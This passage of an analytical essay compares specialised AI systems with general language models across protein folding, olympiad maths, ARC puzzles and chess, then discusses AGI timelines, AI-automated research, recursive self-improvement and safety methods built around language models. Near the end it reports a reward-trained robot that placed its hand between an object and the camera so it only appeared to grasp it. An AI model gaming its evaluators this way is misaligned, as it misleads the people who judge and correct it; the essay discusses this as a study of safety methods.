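The largest SimpleFold model reaches 97 per cent of AlphaFold 2's score on the easier set but only 85 per cent on the harder one. ESMFold does slightly worse than SimpleFold on the harder set even though it keeps a pair table like AlphaFold's, which suggests that most of the gap comes from the missing alignment rather than the missing geometry. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) report a larger effect in *Calpha*. OpenDDE, an open model that predicts structures of proteins and the molecules that bind to them, scored 0.938 on a test called FoldBench with an alignment and 0.438 without one. That difference probably exaggerates how much alignments matter,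 since a model that normally gets an alignment is less likely to have learned to work without one.

So AlphaFold's triangles look less essential than they did in 2020. But SimpleFold, which dropped AlphaFold's design, was trained on experimental structures and about 8.6 million predicted ones, many of them from AlphaFold. Nobody had those predictions in 2020, so we can't tell whether a plain network would have succeeded then.

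Larger versions of SimpleFold do better, as Sutton would expect. The CASP14 score rose by 0.046 as the model grew from 360 million to 3 billion weights. If that rate continued, matching AlphaFold 2 would take roughly 300 times as many weights, or nearly a trillion. This is a crude extrapolation, partly because the largest version also had more training data, but it suggests that searching a database for related proteins is a far more efficient way to reach that accuracy than adding weights.

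SimpleFold was better at one thing, predicting how a protein flexes. Without extra training, its predictions of how much each protein's shape varies correlated at 0.44 with detailed physical simulations, compared with 0.10 for AlphaFold 2. After researchers trained both designs on such simulations, the one derived from AlphaFold was slightly ahead, at 0.48 to 0.45.

### ESMFold2 and AlphaFold 3

In May 2026 Rives's team, now at the non-profit institute Biohub, released ESMFold2. Latent Space's *ESM*, which introduces an interview with Rives, presents the model as an example of the bitter lesson reaching biology. ESMFold2's language model, ESMC, has 6 billion weights. Biohub's *ESMC 6B* puts ESMC's training compute at $2.37\times10^{23}$ FLOP, more than 30 times the upper bound for AlphaFold 2.

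ESMFold2 can work from a sequence alone or use an alignment as well. *Biological Molecules as Language* and Tamarind Bio's *Use ESMFold2 Online* give these results on FoldBench. The first row scores local distances from 0 to 1, and the others give the share of predictions that join the two molecules acceptably:

| Test | ESMFold2, sequence alone | ESMFold2, with alignment | AlphaFold 3, with alignment |
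|---|---|---|---|
| Single proteins | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Antibody and target | 50% | 53% | 47% |
| Protein and DNA | 80% | 79% | 82% |

As expected, the language model does better on antibodies, for which alignments provide little information. Alignments still improve predictions for single proteins, where related sequences are informative. The differences between ESMFold2 and AlphaFold 3 are small, and the developers ran the tests themselves.

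ESMFold2 also has laboratory results, which are much harder to dismiss than a few points on a benchmark. Biohub used it to design new proteins that would attach to five targets in cancer and immunology. Between 36 and 88 per cent of the small designs worked, depending on the target, as did 15 to 29 per cent of those based on antibodies.

ESMFold2 is only partly a success for general methods. According to Tamarind Bio's description, the model's folding network uses triangle multiplication and a diffusion module, both familiar from AlphaFold. Biohub's *ESMFold2* lists AlphaFold's database among the training data. Latent Space acknowledges in a footnote to its own article that this makes the system partly a distillation of AlphaFold and indirectly dependent on alignments. Specialised designs have also advanced since AlphaFold 3 came out in 2024. Sergey Ovchinnikov of MIT told Callaway and Naddaf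 that the results were impressive but not very surprising, because Isomorphic Labs had already unveiled a private model with substantial gains on the same kind of problem.

The better method can also depend on what a biologist wants to know. *When Does Structure Help?* (2026) compared the internal representations of ESM-2 and AlphaFold 2 on three tasks, giving AlphaFold 2 one sequence at a time. ESM-2 did better where evolutionary patterns were enough. AlphaFold 2 had a clear advantage only where the task also required information about how distant parts of the chain fit together.

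### Asking a chat model to fold a protein

All these systems learned from protein data, so their results don't show what an ordinary LLM can do. To test that, Liu and colleagues gave versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek a protein's sequence and asked for the position of one carbon atom in each residue, without letting them use tools. On 180 proteins of up to 300 residues, the average TM-scores were between 0.147 and 0.224. A random walk, which places each atom a step from the last in a random direction, scored between 0.138 and 0.149.

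The chat models were therefore barely better than chance. They were probably trained on some of the Protein Data Bank's public text files, but evidently learned very little about folding from predicting the next token in them. The test used a single prompt, and an LLM that could run ESMFold would have done far better.

Researchers can also train a chat model to fold. Liu and colleagues took Qwen3.5-9B, an open LLM, fed it ESM-2's description of each residue, trained it mostly on protein tasks and attached SimpleFold's structure generator to its output. Lu, Bau and Jin (2026), in *RumiFold*, kept the weights of a similar LLM fixed and added about 700 million new ones. Their structure generator is a single layer with only 45,000 weights, so the LLM's own layers do nearly all the folding. Both teams used FoldBench and CASP16:

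| System | FoldBench | CASP16 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenDDE, with alignment | 0.938 | 0.872 |
| ESMFold | 0.869 | 0.762 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion weights | 0.842 | 0.704 |
| RumiFold | 0.840 | 0.714 |
| Calpha | 0.808 | 0.635 |

A modified chat model can roughly match SimpleFold, but both get their information about the sequence from a protein language model, and both are well behind a specialised system with an alignment. Liu and colleagues also connected ESM-2 to the structure generator without the chat model. This version did better on all three test sets, mainly because of its results on longer proteins. The two versions were trained differently, so the chat model may not explain the whole difference. Training on proteins also lowered Calpha's score on a set of general knowledge and reasoning questions from 77.4 to 70.3 per cent.

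RumiFold provides some evidence that general training helps. Lu and colleagues found that it folded proteins better with the LLM's normal weights than with shuffled or random ones. Some of the attention heads that track which residues touch had matched repeated words in the original LLM. Learning to fold also helped the model answer questions about what a protein does. It scored 0.683 on a standard test, compared with 0.638 for a matched model without the folding stage and 0.666 for the best earlier system. But on proteins unlike those in the training data, RumiFold was no better than that earlier system.

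The main reason to build such a model is that it might combine a protein's structure with everything scientists have written about the protein. Neither team has done this yet. In RumiFold, the predicted structure can't depend on the question, and Liu and colleagues list the effect of language reasoning on structure as future work.

### Olympiad mathematics

In mathematics, general systems caught up with specialised ones within a year. The International Mathematical Olympiad gives talented school students six problems, worth seven points each, over two 4.5-hour sessions.

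Google DeepMind tried the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems with two specialised systems. AlphaProof, which writes its proofs in Lean, trained during the contest on variations of each problem it was trying to solve. AlphaGeometry 2 solves geometry problems, using a language model to suggest extra points and lines and a symbolic program to work out what follows from them. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers marked the proofs.

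The systems had advantages that students don't get. People translated the problems into formal language for the systems, and AlphaProof took up to three days on some problems, though AlphaGeometry 2 needed only 19 seconds for its problem.

In 2025 an advanced version of Google's LLM Gemini read the International Mathematical Olympiad problems and wrote its proofs in English, within the students' time limit. It solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, the minimum for gold. The olympiad's coordinators marked its work. OpenAI reported the same score for an experimental LLM that had the same time limit and no tools, and three former medallists marked its proofs. There were claims of perfect scores in 2026, but their reliability depends on how the proofs were marked.

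| | DeepMind's specialised systems, 2024 | Gemini, 2025 | OpenAI's LLM, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points out of 42 | 28 | 35 | 35 |
| Language of the proofs | Formal | English | English |
| Time | Up to three days for a problem | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Two sessions of 4.5 hours |
| Markers | Two mathematicians | Olympiad coordinators | Three former medallists |

The problems change every year, so seven extra points don't measure progress precisely. Google had also given Gemini a collection of good solutions and some general hints about olympiad problems, so it was more specialised than an ordinary chatbot. Still, the LLM was a clear improvement because it needed no translation and far less time.

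Specialised provers also kept improving. Harmonic, a start-up, reported that its system Aristotle had solved five of the 2025 problems with proofs that Lean could verify. Aristotle combines a search for formal proofs with an LLM that reasons informally and a separate geometry program, so its result doesn't clearly favour either approach. Since then LLMs have learned to write Lean proofs themselves, and many of the results that OpenAI published in October 2026 included one. LLMs now do the work of specialised provers, but mathematicians still rely on Lean, a specialised program, to check the proofs.

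### ARC puzzles

François Chollet, a former Google engineer, designed the puzzles in his Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, to expose what he saw as the basic weakness of deep learning. In a 2019 paper he argued that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, not its skill at any particular task. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example "fill every closed shape with yellow", and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old ones shouldn't help much. In 2024 Chollet was still arguing that LLMs mainly retrieve memorised patterns and would fail on really new tasks.

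At that point the evidence supported him, since GPT-4o solved about 5 per cent of the puzzles. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, an LLM trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained it on some of the public puzzles, but the test puzzles were different. Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough. He suggested that o3 was searching for a solution as it reasoned rather than retrieving one. This is similar to LeCun's point that a system with search is no longer a pure LLM.

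A specialised reply came in October 2025 from Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau at Samsung's laboratory in Montreal. Her Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million weights, a tiny fraction of the number in a leading LLM. It holds the puzzle $x$, a current answer $y$ and a scratchpad $z$, which is just a list of numbers, and it applies one small network $f$ repeatedly:

$$z\leftarrow f(x,y,z)\quad\text{six times, then}\quad y\leftarrow f(y,z).$$

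The cycle runs many times, so a two-layer network can keep correcting its answer, much as AlphaFold refines a structure by feeding it back through the network. To get enough training data from a small number of puzzles, Jolicoeur-Martineau made about a thousand altered copies of each by swapping colours, rotating and reflecting. The model also trained on the worked examples in the test puzzles, but not on the answers it was tested on.

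The Tiny Recursive Model, a network small enough to fit on a phone, scored about 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2. In the paper's comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading LLM earlier that year, scored 37 and 5 per cent, and xAI's Grok 4 scored 67 and 16. The small network beat some of the largest models, though not the best one. But it can only solve the kind of puzzle it was trained on, and must be retrained for a game such as sudoku.

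The tiny network's advantage over the leading LLMs didn't last. In tests by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, the network had solved 40 per cent of ARC-AGI-1 for $1.76 a puzzle. By early 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had solved 98 per cent for $0.52 a puzzle in the foundation's tests. Comparing these prices is a little unfair, because the tiny network has to train on each batch of puzzles, while the LLM's enormous training cost is spread over all its customers. But being able to spread that cost is also the economic advantage of a general model.

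ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the grids with small video games that come without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of them. These are the foundation's best scores for LLMs:

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
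| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, harness with OpenAI's features | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It shows the model the screen, passes on its moves and controls how much of the earlier play the model can still see. The last two scores come from the same model on the same day, with different harnesses. The second harness used features OpenAI had designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long task, and the foundation treats 62.7 per cent as the figure to compare with other models. Either number is a defensible measure of how good Astra is at new games. The difference between them suggests that much of Astra's remaining difficulty was in keeping track of a long game, which is close to the weakness in memory that Hassabis has described.

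Chollet was right that the LLMs of 2019 to 2024 handled new puzzles badly. His stronger claim, that this was a limit of the whole approach, now looks wrong unless models that reason at length don't count as LLMs. His definition of intelligence may hold up better, because it is based on how much experience a system needs, and before playing its first game, an LLM has already had far more experience than any person.

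### Why chess engines still lead

Specialised programs still dominate chess, which has clear rules and perfect scoring and has been studied with computers for longer than any of these other problems. Stockfish, the best-known engine, combines a search through millions of positions a second with a small neural network that evaluates each one. Its rating is above 3,500, while the best human players reach about 2,850. When eight LLMs played a public tournament in August 2025, the former world champion Magnus Carlsen guessed that the winner, OpenAI's o3, was playing at about 1,200, the level of a casual club player. Newer LLMs have presumably improved, but they are still far weaker than Stockfish.

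The design of the network isn't what holds them back. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer with 270 million weights on positions from 10 million games, using Stockfish's evaluations as the correct answers. Without searching ahead, the model reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people. It was still weaker than Stockfish, and like SimpleFold, it had learned from a specialised system.

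Chess also shows that Sutton's lesson and the case for specialised systems can both be right. Stockfish wins through search and learning, the two methods he recommends, applied only to chess. An LLM that generates hundreds of tokens to evaluate a single move will always use far more computation than Stockfish, which does the same in a millionth of a second. An LLM that needs a good move should therefore run Stockfish. Weather forecasting is similar, because a program that turns millions of measurements into millions of predictions gains little from putting them into words.

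### Data, checking and cost

LLMs caught up fastest where their general training was already useful. Olympiad proofs use ideas that mathematicians have explained in print many times, and the reasoning can be done in words. An LLM therefore starts with most of what it needs and can learn the rest by practising on problems with known answers. But almost nothing people have written helps predict the positions of a protein's atoms to within an ångström, so a general model has to learn folding nearly from scratch, from the same limited data as a specialised one.

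A good way to check answers speeds up any system that can learn from it, but doesn't determine whether a specialised or general system does better. In Sequoia Capital's *DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli on AI's Scientific Revolution*, Kohli advises looking for problems with a "trustworthy function evaluator", meaning a quick and objective way of scoring results. Mathematics has such an evaluator and chess has a perfect one, yet LLMs took the lead in mathematics while Stockfish kept its lead in chess.

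Cost matters most when people ask the same kind of question many times. Biohub's atlas contains 1.1 billion predicted structures. At $0.52 each, Gemini's cost per ARC puzzle, that many answers would cost about $570 million. Tamarind Bio reports that ESMFold2 takes under 16 seconds to predict the structure of a protein of 1,024 residues, which suggests that a specialised model is much cheaper for such work. For a problem that comes up once, such as proving a particular theorem, building a specialised system would usually cost more than asking an LLM.

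These patterns come from very few problems, and they could change if LLMs learn to build good specialised models cheaply. Ben-Tal thinks general AI could take over all scientific work, but says he doesn't know what will happen.

When a general method overtakes a specialised one, the specialised one has often made that possible by supplying training data. SimpleFold and ESMFold2 both learned from AlphaFold's predictions, and the chess transformer learned from Stockfish's evaluations. If SimpleFold's successors eventually beat AlphaFold, AlphaFold's specialised engineering will not have been wasted. Without it, the successors would have had only experimental structures to learn from, and Jumper found that there were too few of those.

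## What a different approach would mean for timelines

Even if LLMs can't lead to general AI, general AI could still arrive soon. People often conclude that it must be decades away if LLMs are not enough, but the timeline also depends on how quickly researchers would find a better approach.

If AI progress requires a new approach, there would be some delay while somebody finds the idea and scales it up. LLMs could shorten the delay by helping with the research. Scaling up might also happen very suddenly, since a better method could immediately run on the computers companies have already built for LLMs.

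### An illustrative forecast

Some invented numbers show how the delay and the help from LLMs interact. Let $q$ be the chance that LLMs suffice for general AI, $a$ the chance of general AI by 2032 if they do, and $b$ the chance by the same date if they don't. The total is

$$P=qa+(1-q)b.$$

Suppose the chance of general AI by 2032 is 60 per cent if LLMs suffice and 15 per cent if they don't. Someone who is 70 per cent sure that LLMs suffice should then put the overall chance at 46.5 per cent, while someone who is 30 per cent sure should put it at 28.5 per cent.

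Now suppose that LLMs are good enough research assistants to raise $b$ from 15 to 40 per cent:

| Belief that LLMs suffice | Total if $b$ is 15% | Total if $b$ is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 46.5% | 54% |
| 30% | 28.5% | 46% |

These two people still disagree about LLMs as much as before, but their forecasts now differ by 8 points instead of 18. Their disagreement affects that gap only in proportion to $a-b$.

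The 40 per cent is the most questionable number here because it applies only if LLMs lack something important, which might be something a researcher needs to invent a new approach. If they lack good judgment about which ideas to pursue, they probably won't help much with the search, but if they lack only physical skills, they could still be excellent at designing their successors.

### From an idea to wide use

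Google researchers published the transformer in June 2017, and ChatGPT came out in November 2022, nearly five and a half years later. Diffusion took about seven years to go from a 2015 paper to popular image generators. In the late 1980s, LeCun was already training the kind of network that took over image recognition in 2012.

Reinforcement learning on checkable problems spread much faster. OpenAI previewed o1, its first model to reason at length, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released a strong competitor in January 2025. Developers could apply the method to LLMs they already had.

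Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brain-like AI might work, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that even a completely different approach could develop faster than LLMs did. By his count, LLMs took five years, from 2018, when in his view they didn't yet exist, to GPT-4 in 2023. During that time companies had to build huge data centres and train a large pool of specialists, which a successor would already have.

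This history covers only ideas that succeeded, and measures only how long they took to spread once somebody had them, so we can't use it to estimate how long researchers will take to find the next one. They may already have it, since LeCun proposed JEPA in 2022, or they may need several more ideas. The popularity of LLMs could also have made the wait longer. One of Byrnes's readers quotes François Chollet's claim that OpenAI set back progress towards general AI by "probably like five to 10 years", by ending open publication at the leading laboratories and drawing attention away from other work. Chollet's figure is a guess that nobody can test.

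### How much AI research AI already does

The leading laboratories now publish their own measures of how much AI helps with AI research. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* "Leads" is level AL4 on a scale developed by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL3, it does large parts of a task under close direction. More than 90 per cent of the work had reached at least AL3, and none was at AL5.

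Anthropic used Slack messages and other internal records to estimate that Claude leads 26% of its AI R&D work. It acknowledges that laboratories have no standard way to measure this and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

The share of the work Claude does is also different from how much it speeds up research. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only $1/0.74\approx1.35$ times as fast. AI speeds up some of the other work too, so the real gain could be larger. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's August risk report, AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

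OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern", which its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. But people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. The agents are mostly speeding up coding, troubleshooting and experiments, and people still choose the direction of the research.

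Outside tests give reasons for caution. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are a small sample, but they point to the same weakness as METR's November tests, in which models designed evaluations that METR's staff didn't find useful. Naam analyzed OpenAI's real research tasks and also found much slower progress than benchmarks suggest.

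Researchers can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. In an experiment METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI tools, yet believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* gives this as a reason to doubt Anthropic's survey evidence. It also warns that AI could substantially speed up research well before it does all of the work.

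### Whether the speed-up can sustain itself

AI that speeds up AI research might set off a loop, in which better algorithms make models more capable, and those models help find still better algorithms. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out when this loop would keep accelerating without any more staff or chips. Their condition is

$$r\times\varepsilon_{R,C}\times\varepsilon_{C,A}>1.$$

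Here $r$ is how strongly algorithmic progress responds to research effort. They set it at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. The term $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is about 6.5, so making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to a model's score on Epoch's Capabilities Index. The remaining term, $\varepsilon_{R,C}$, is how much each extra point increases research effort, and it must exceed $1/6.5$, or about 15 per cent.

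The actual increase seems to have been smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Anthropic's staff have estimated that AI makes them about four times as productive. If that whole gain came with those 16 points, each point added

$$\frac{\ln 4}{16}\approx0.087,$$

or about 9 per cent. To reach 15 per cent per point, the total gain would have to be roughly tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is itself very likely too high. But 9 per cent is an average over the whole period, and they expect the gain from each point to be rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

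AI could still help a new approach arrive sooner without passing this threshold. If it doubled the speed of a ten-year search, the search would take five years. The more serious doubt is whether AI speeds up the right kind of research.

Suppose a training run has two equally expensive parts, and AI can improve only one. Making that part ten times cheaper reduces the total cost from 2 units to 1.1, and no further improvement to it could bring the total below 1. Progress would come in a spurt and then stall until somebody improved the other part. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI agents may be good at improving benchmark scores but worse at major breakthroughs, such as models that learn efficiently in new surroundings. LeCun, Silver and Sutton are looking for that kind of breakthrough. An agent trying to improve a benchmark score could still stumble on such a method.

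Some evidence suggests that AI's judgment about research is improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers at making AI research decisions 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes faster progress on CORE-Bench, which gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test 15 months later. But reproducing a result is much easier than finding one, because the model is working towards a known answer. The 64 per cent figure is more relevant to the search for a new approach, though Anthropic was assessing its own product.

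Companies and governments could also slow research. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Having fewer data centres would slow progress on LLMs more than progress on a method that needs little computing power.

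### A brain-like method on very few chips

Byrnes doesn't think LLMs will ever lead to general AI, yet he expects the final stage to be more sudden than most believers in LLMs do. He starts from the human brain, which runs a learning algorithm that can do everything people do. The algorithm's design has to be simple enough to fit in a genome of about 25,000 genes, which also has to describe the rest of the body. With that one design, unmodified, people invented farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes concludes that a much better learning method exists and that researchers haven't found it yet.

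Byrnes guesses that AI with human ability and speed would need about the computing power of one gaming graphics chip, both to run and to train. He expects training to take less than a thousandth of the compute that LLMs used in 2022. GPT-4 took about $2\times10^{25}$ FLOP, so his estimate implies at most $2\times10^{22}$, or around three times the ceiling for AlphaFold 2. If he is right, researchers already have far more computing power than they need. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each sustaining $4\times10^{14}$ operations per second, could do $2\times10^{22}$ operations in about eight minutes. A real training run would take longer because some steps must wait for others, and Byrnes guesses it would take a couple of weeks.

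Byrnes also thinks developers would need only 0 to 30 person-years of work to get from a system that seems irrelevant to general AI to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people in nearly every field. He thinks this could take anywhere from no time to two years. He compares it to AlphaZero, which had no human games to imitate. Getting such a system to the level of a skilled player took a lot of work, but making it superhuman took very little more. An LLM, by contrast, gets much of its ability early by imitating people, and he expects it to struggle to go much further.

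This argument is strongest against the assumption that the next approach must need even bigger data centres. The claim about one gaming chip is much weaker. One reader points out that the brain has about 100 trillion connections. If each needs a byte of memory, that comes to 100 terabytes, about 3,000 times what a high-end gaming chip holds. The reader admits that treating connections as network weights is very rough and that the brain may use them inefficiently. In an earlier post, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes acknowledges that a forecast on the site Metaculus put the compute needed for general AI orders of magnitude above his own estimate.

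History doesn't clearly support small-scale breakthroughs either. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that pretraining algorithms have improved by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 for small ones. If the next approach follows the same pattern, it may look unimpressive until someone tries it on a large scale. A small team would then have trouble recognising its value, and a large company would probably be the first to see how well it worked.

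Another reader notes that several rival designs, including Mamba and RWKV, have roughly matched the transformer without beating it by much, which may mean most of the remaining gains come from scale. Someone replies that these designs all learn in much the same way, so they might share a limit that a different kind of learning would avoid. Their results are evidence that a better network for predicting text is unlikely, but only weak evidence against the brain-like method Byrnes expects.

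Byrnes thinks LLMs will help find the new approach only as ordinary research tools, like search engines or programming libraries. In 2025 he gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of something that can stay undiscovered for a long time despite a large reward. In November 2026 the Lean community certified a proof that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had found with Claude. By Alpöge's account, Claude did part of the mathematics. No search engine could have done that, so it counts against Byrnes's low opinion of LLMs as research partners. The proof doesn't refute his main argument, though, because a computer can check a proof far more easily than it can recognise a better theory of learning.

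Researchers may also be able to add the missing piece to an LLM, as one reader suggests. The combined system would start with everything the LLM has already learned, and companies could try the addition on their existing models as quickly as they adopted reinforcement learning. The change could be nearly as sudden as in Byrnes's scenario, but only organisations with a leading LLM could build such a system.

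OpenAI has shown how quickly a company can move computing power between projects. When it restricted work on GPT-6 Astra on 7 August, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 per cent over the following week. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the loss. OpenAI takes this as evidence that researchers will find new uses for compute when controls restrict the old ones. But all this work was on models OpenAI already knew how to train. A very different learning method would need new software, and it might run poorly on chips designed for transformers, as Hooker's essay on hardware suggests.

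### What forecasters assume

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, for a report it published in March 2025. Seventy-six per cent said "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce general AI.

The question behind this result was about scaling alone, though people often treat the result as a vote against LLMs. Someone who expects LLMs to reach general AI once they can learn continually could also have answered "unlikely", because continual learning requires a new idea. Respondents weren't asked for a date either. And the 76 per cent is a share of people, so it doesn't imply a 24 per cent chance that LLMs suffice, and we can't use 24 per cent as $q$ in the illustration.

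Forecasts that give dates usually don't specify which approach would get there. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Under the survey's demanding definition, general AI had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, compared with 2047 for superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

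In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected the first general AI system in October 2032. Part of the eighteen-year gap must come from the two forecasts' different definitions and participants. The Metaculus definition is demanding in a different way, because it includes assembling a model car from instructions. Neither forecast shows how many people expect LLMs to suffice and how many expect a successor to arrive quickly.

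The AI Futures Project relies more openly on continued progress from LLMs. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, puts the doubling time of METR's time horizons at 4 to 4.5 months. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, expects a sudden final stage, as Byrnes does, but for almost the opposite reason. According to Byrnes, *AI 2027* assumes that getting from the first impressive systems to superintelligence would take millions of person-years of research, which AI systems would do very quickly. Laboratories would first see AI taking over their research, so this kind of acceleration would probably come with more warning than Byrnes's version, which might give almost none.

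Experts haven't generally assumed either kind of acceleration. In August 2025 METR asked about the growth of effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips. The median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that this growth would become three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 per cent. Those forecasts are over a year old and came before most of the laboratories' measurements.

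A public bet between the researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush does concern the approach. Frankle wins if transformer-like models still lead most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. But the bet is about language benchmarks rather than general AI, and a system that learns in a very different way could still use a transformer. It would be better to ask forecasters for $q$, $a$ and $b$ separately.

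### What would change the forecast

Some observations would mainly change the belief that LLMs suffice, while others would change how soon a successor might arrive:

| Observation | Reasonable change |
|---|---|
| An LLM agent learns unfamiliar jobs over a year and keeps its old skills | Raise $q$ |
| LLMs stop improving at judgment and physical tasks despite much more training | Lower $q$ |
| An AI system proposes a new way of learning that rival laboratories adopt | Raise $b$ |
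| Outsiders confirm that AI has made research several times faster | Raise both $a$ and $b$ |
| A small model that isn't an LLM learns a wide range of skills from little data | Raise $b$ and expect less warning |

Suppose LLMs stop improving at judgment, and that this is three times as likely if they don't suffice as if they do. Someone who was 70 per cent sure that LLMs suffice should then be about 44 per cent sure. In the illustration, their forecast for 2032 falls from 46.5 to about 35 per cent if $b$ is 15 per cent, but only from 54 to about 49 per cent if $b$ is 40 per cent. LLMs with poor judgment would also be worse at finding a successor, so this person should probably lower $b$ too.

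The laboratories' next reports could provide useful evidence about AI's role in research. A confirmed case of AI choosing an unpopular research direction that turned out well would be more informative than a rise from 26 to 50 per cent in the share of work that Claude "leads". *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that outsiders depend almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies. It says the existing evidence is not enough to forecast automated research, and that extreme scenarios may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

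The small model that learns from little data would be the easiest of these signs to miss. Byrnes expects the method that leads to superintelligence to look like a niche research topic, perhaps with a few uses in robotics, until shortly before superintelligence arrives. If he is right, the lack of an impressive rival to LLMs today is only weak evidence that a successor is far away.

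## Safety methods and laws that assume language models

Some of today's safety methods need a model that understands English or that learned by imitating people, while others would apply to almost any software. The first kind might not work on a successor to LLMs, which would be a problem if one arrived with little warning. Laws on advanced AI might not apply to a successor either, because most of them identify the models they cover by how much computing power went into training, and European regulators also look at whether a model produces language.

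Two possible successors to language models are useful for comparison. One is a planner of the kind LeCun is developing, which uses a world model to predict the results of possible actions and picks the best action. The other is an agent of the kind Silver hopes to build, which learns only from reward, without human text.

### What safety methods need from a model

The simplest way to influence an LLM is to tell it what to do. In a method called constitutional AI, developers write principles in ordinary English, such as a rule against helping with fraud, and train the model to criticise and correct its own answers using them. This works because the model has already learned roughly what "fraud" means from human writing. V-JEPA 2, Meta's robot planner, takes a picture of its goal and can't read a rule. Engineers could use an LLM to turn the rule into a score for each outcome the planner predicts,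 but the robot's safety would then depend on how well the score captured the rule. An agent that learns only from reward wouldn't understand the word "fraud" until someone rewarded it for responding to the word in some way, and even then it might learn something other than what they intended.

Preference training, in which people or models mark the better of two answers, relies on pretraining in a way that a formula makes clear. Developers usually reward good answers but also penalise the model for drifting far from the version they started with. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the starting model gives answer $y$, and $r(y)$ is that answer's score, the ideal result is

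$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Training therefore multiplies probabilities that are already there. Suppose a model gives a helpful answer 10 per cent of the time and an evasive one 90 per cent of the time, and the scores favour the helpful answer by a factor of 20. Its share rises to $2/(2+0.9)$, or about 69 per cent. In a network that produces random letters, a sensible answer might have a probability of $10^{-50}$, and multiplying that by 20 achieves nothing.

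Developers can still train an agent from scratch on people's comparisons if they drop the penalty and let the agent explore. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by having people judge, about 900 times, which of two short clips looked better. But in another of their tests, a robot meant to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be grasping it. The method would also work for either successor, but developers wouldn't have a starting model that already behaves roughly like a person.

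Developers can also read the reasoning that an LLM writes out before it answers. They can do this because the model does some of its work in words, whereas a planner or a reward-trained agent might work entirely in lists of numbers.

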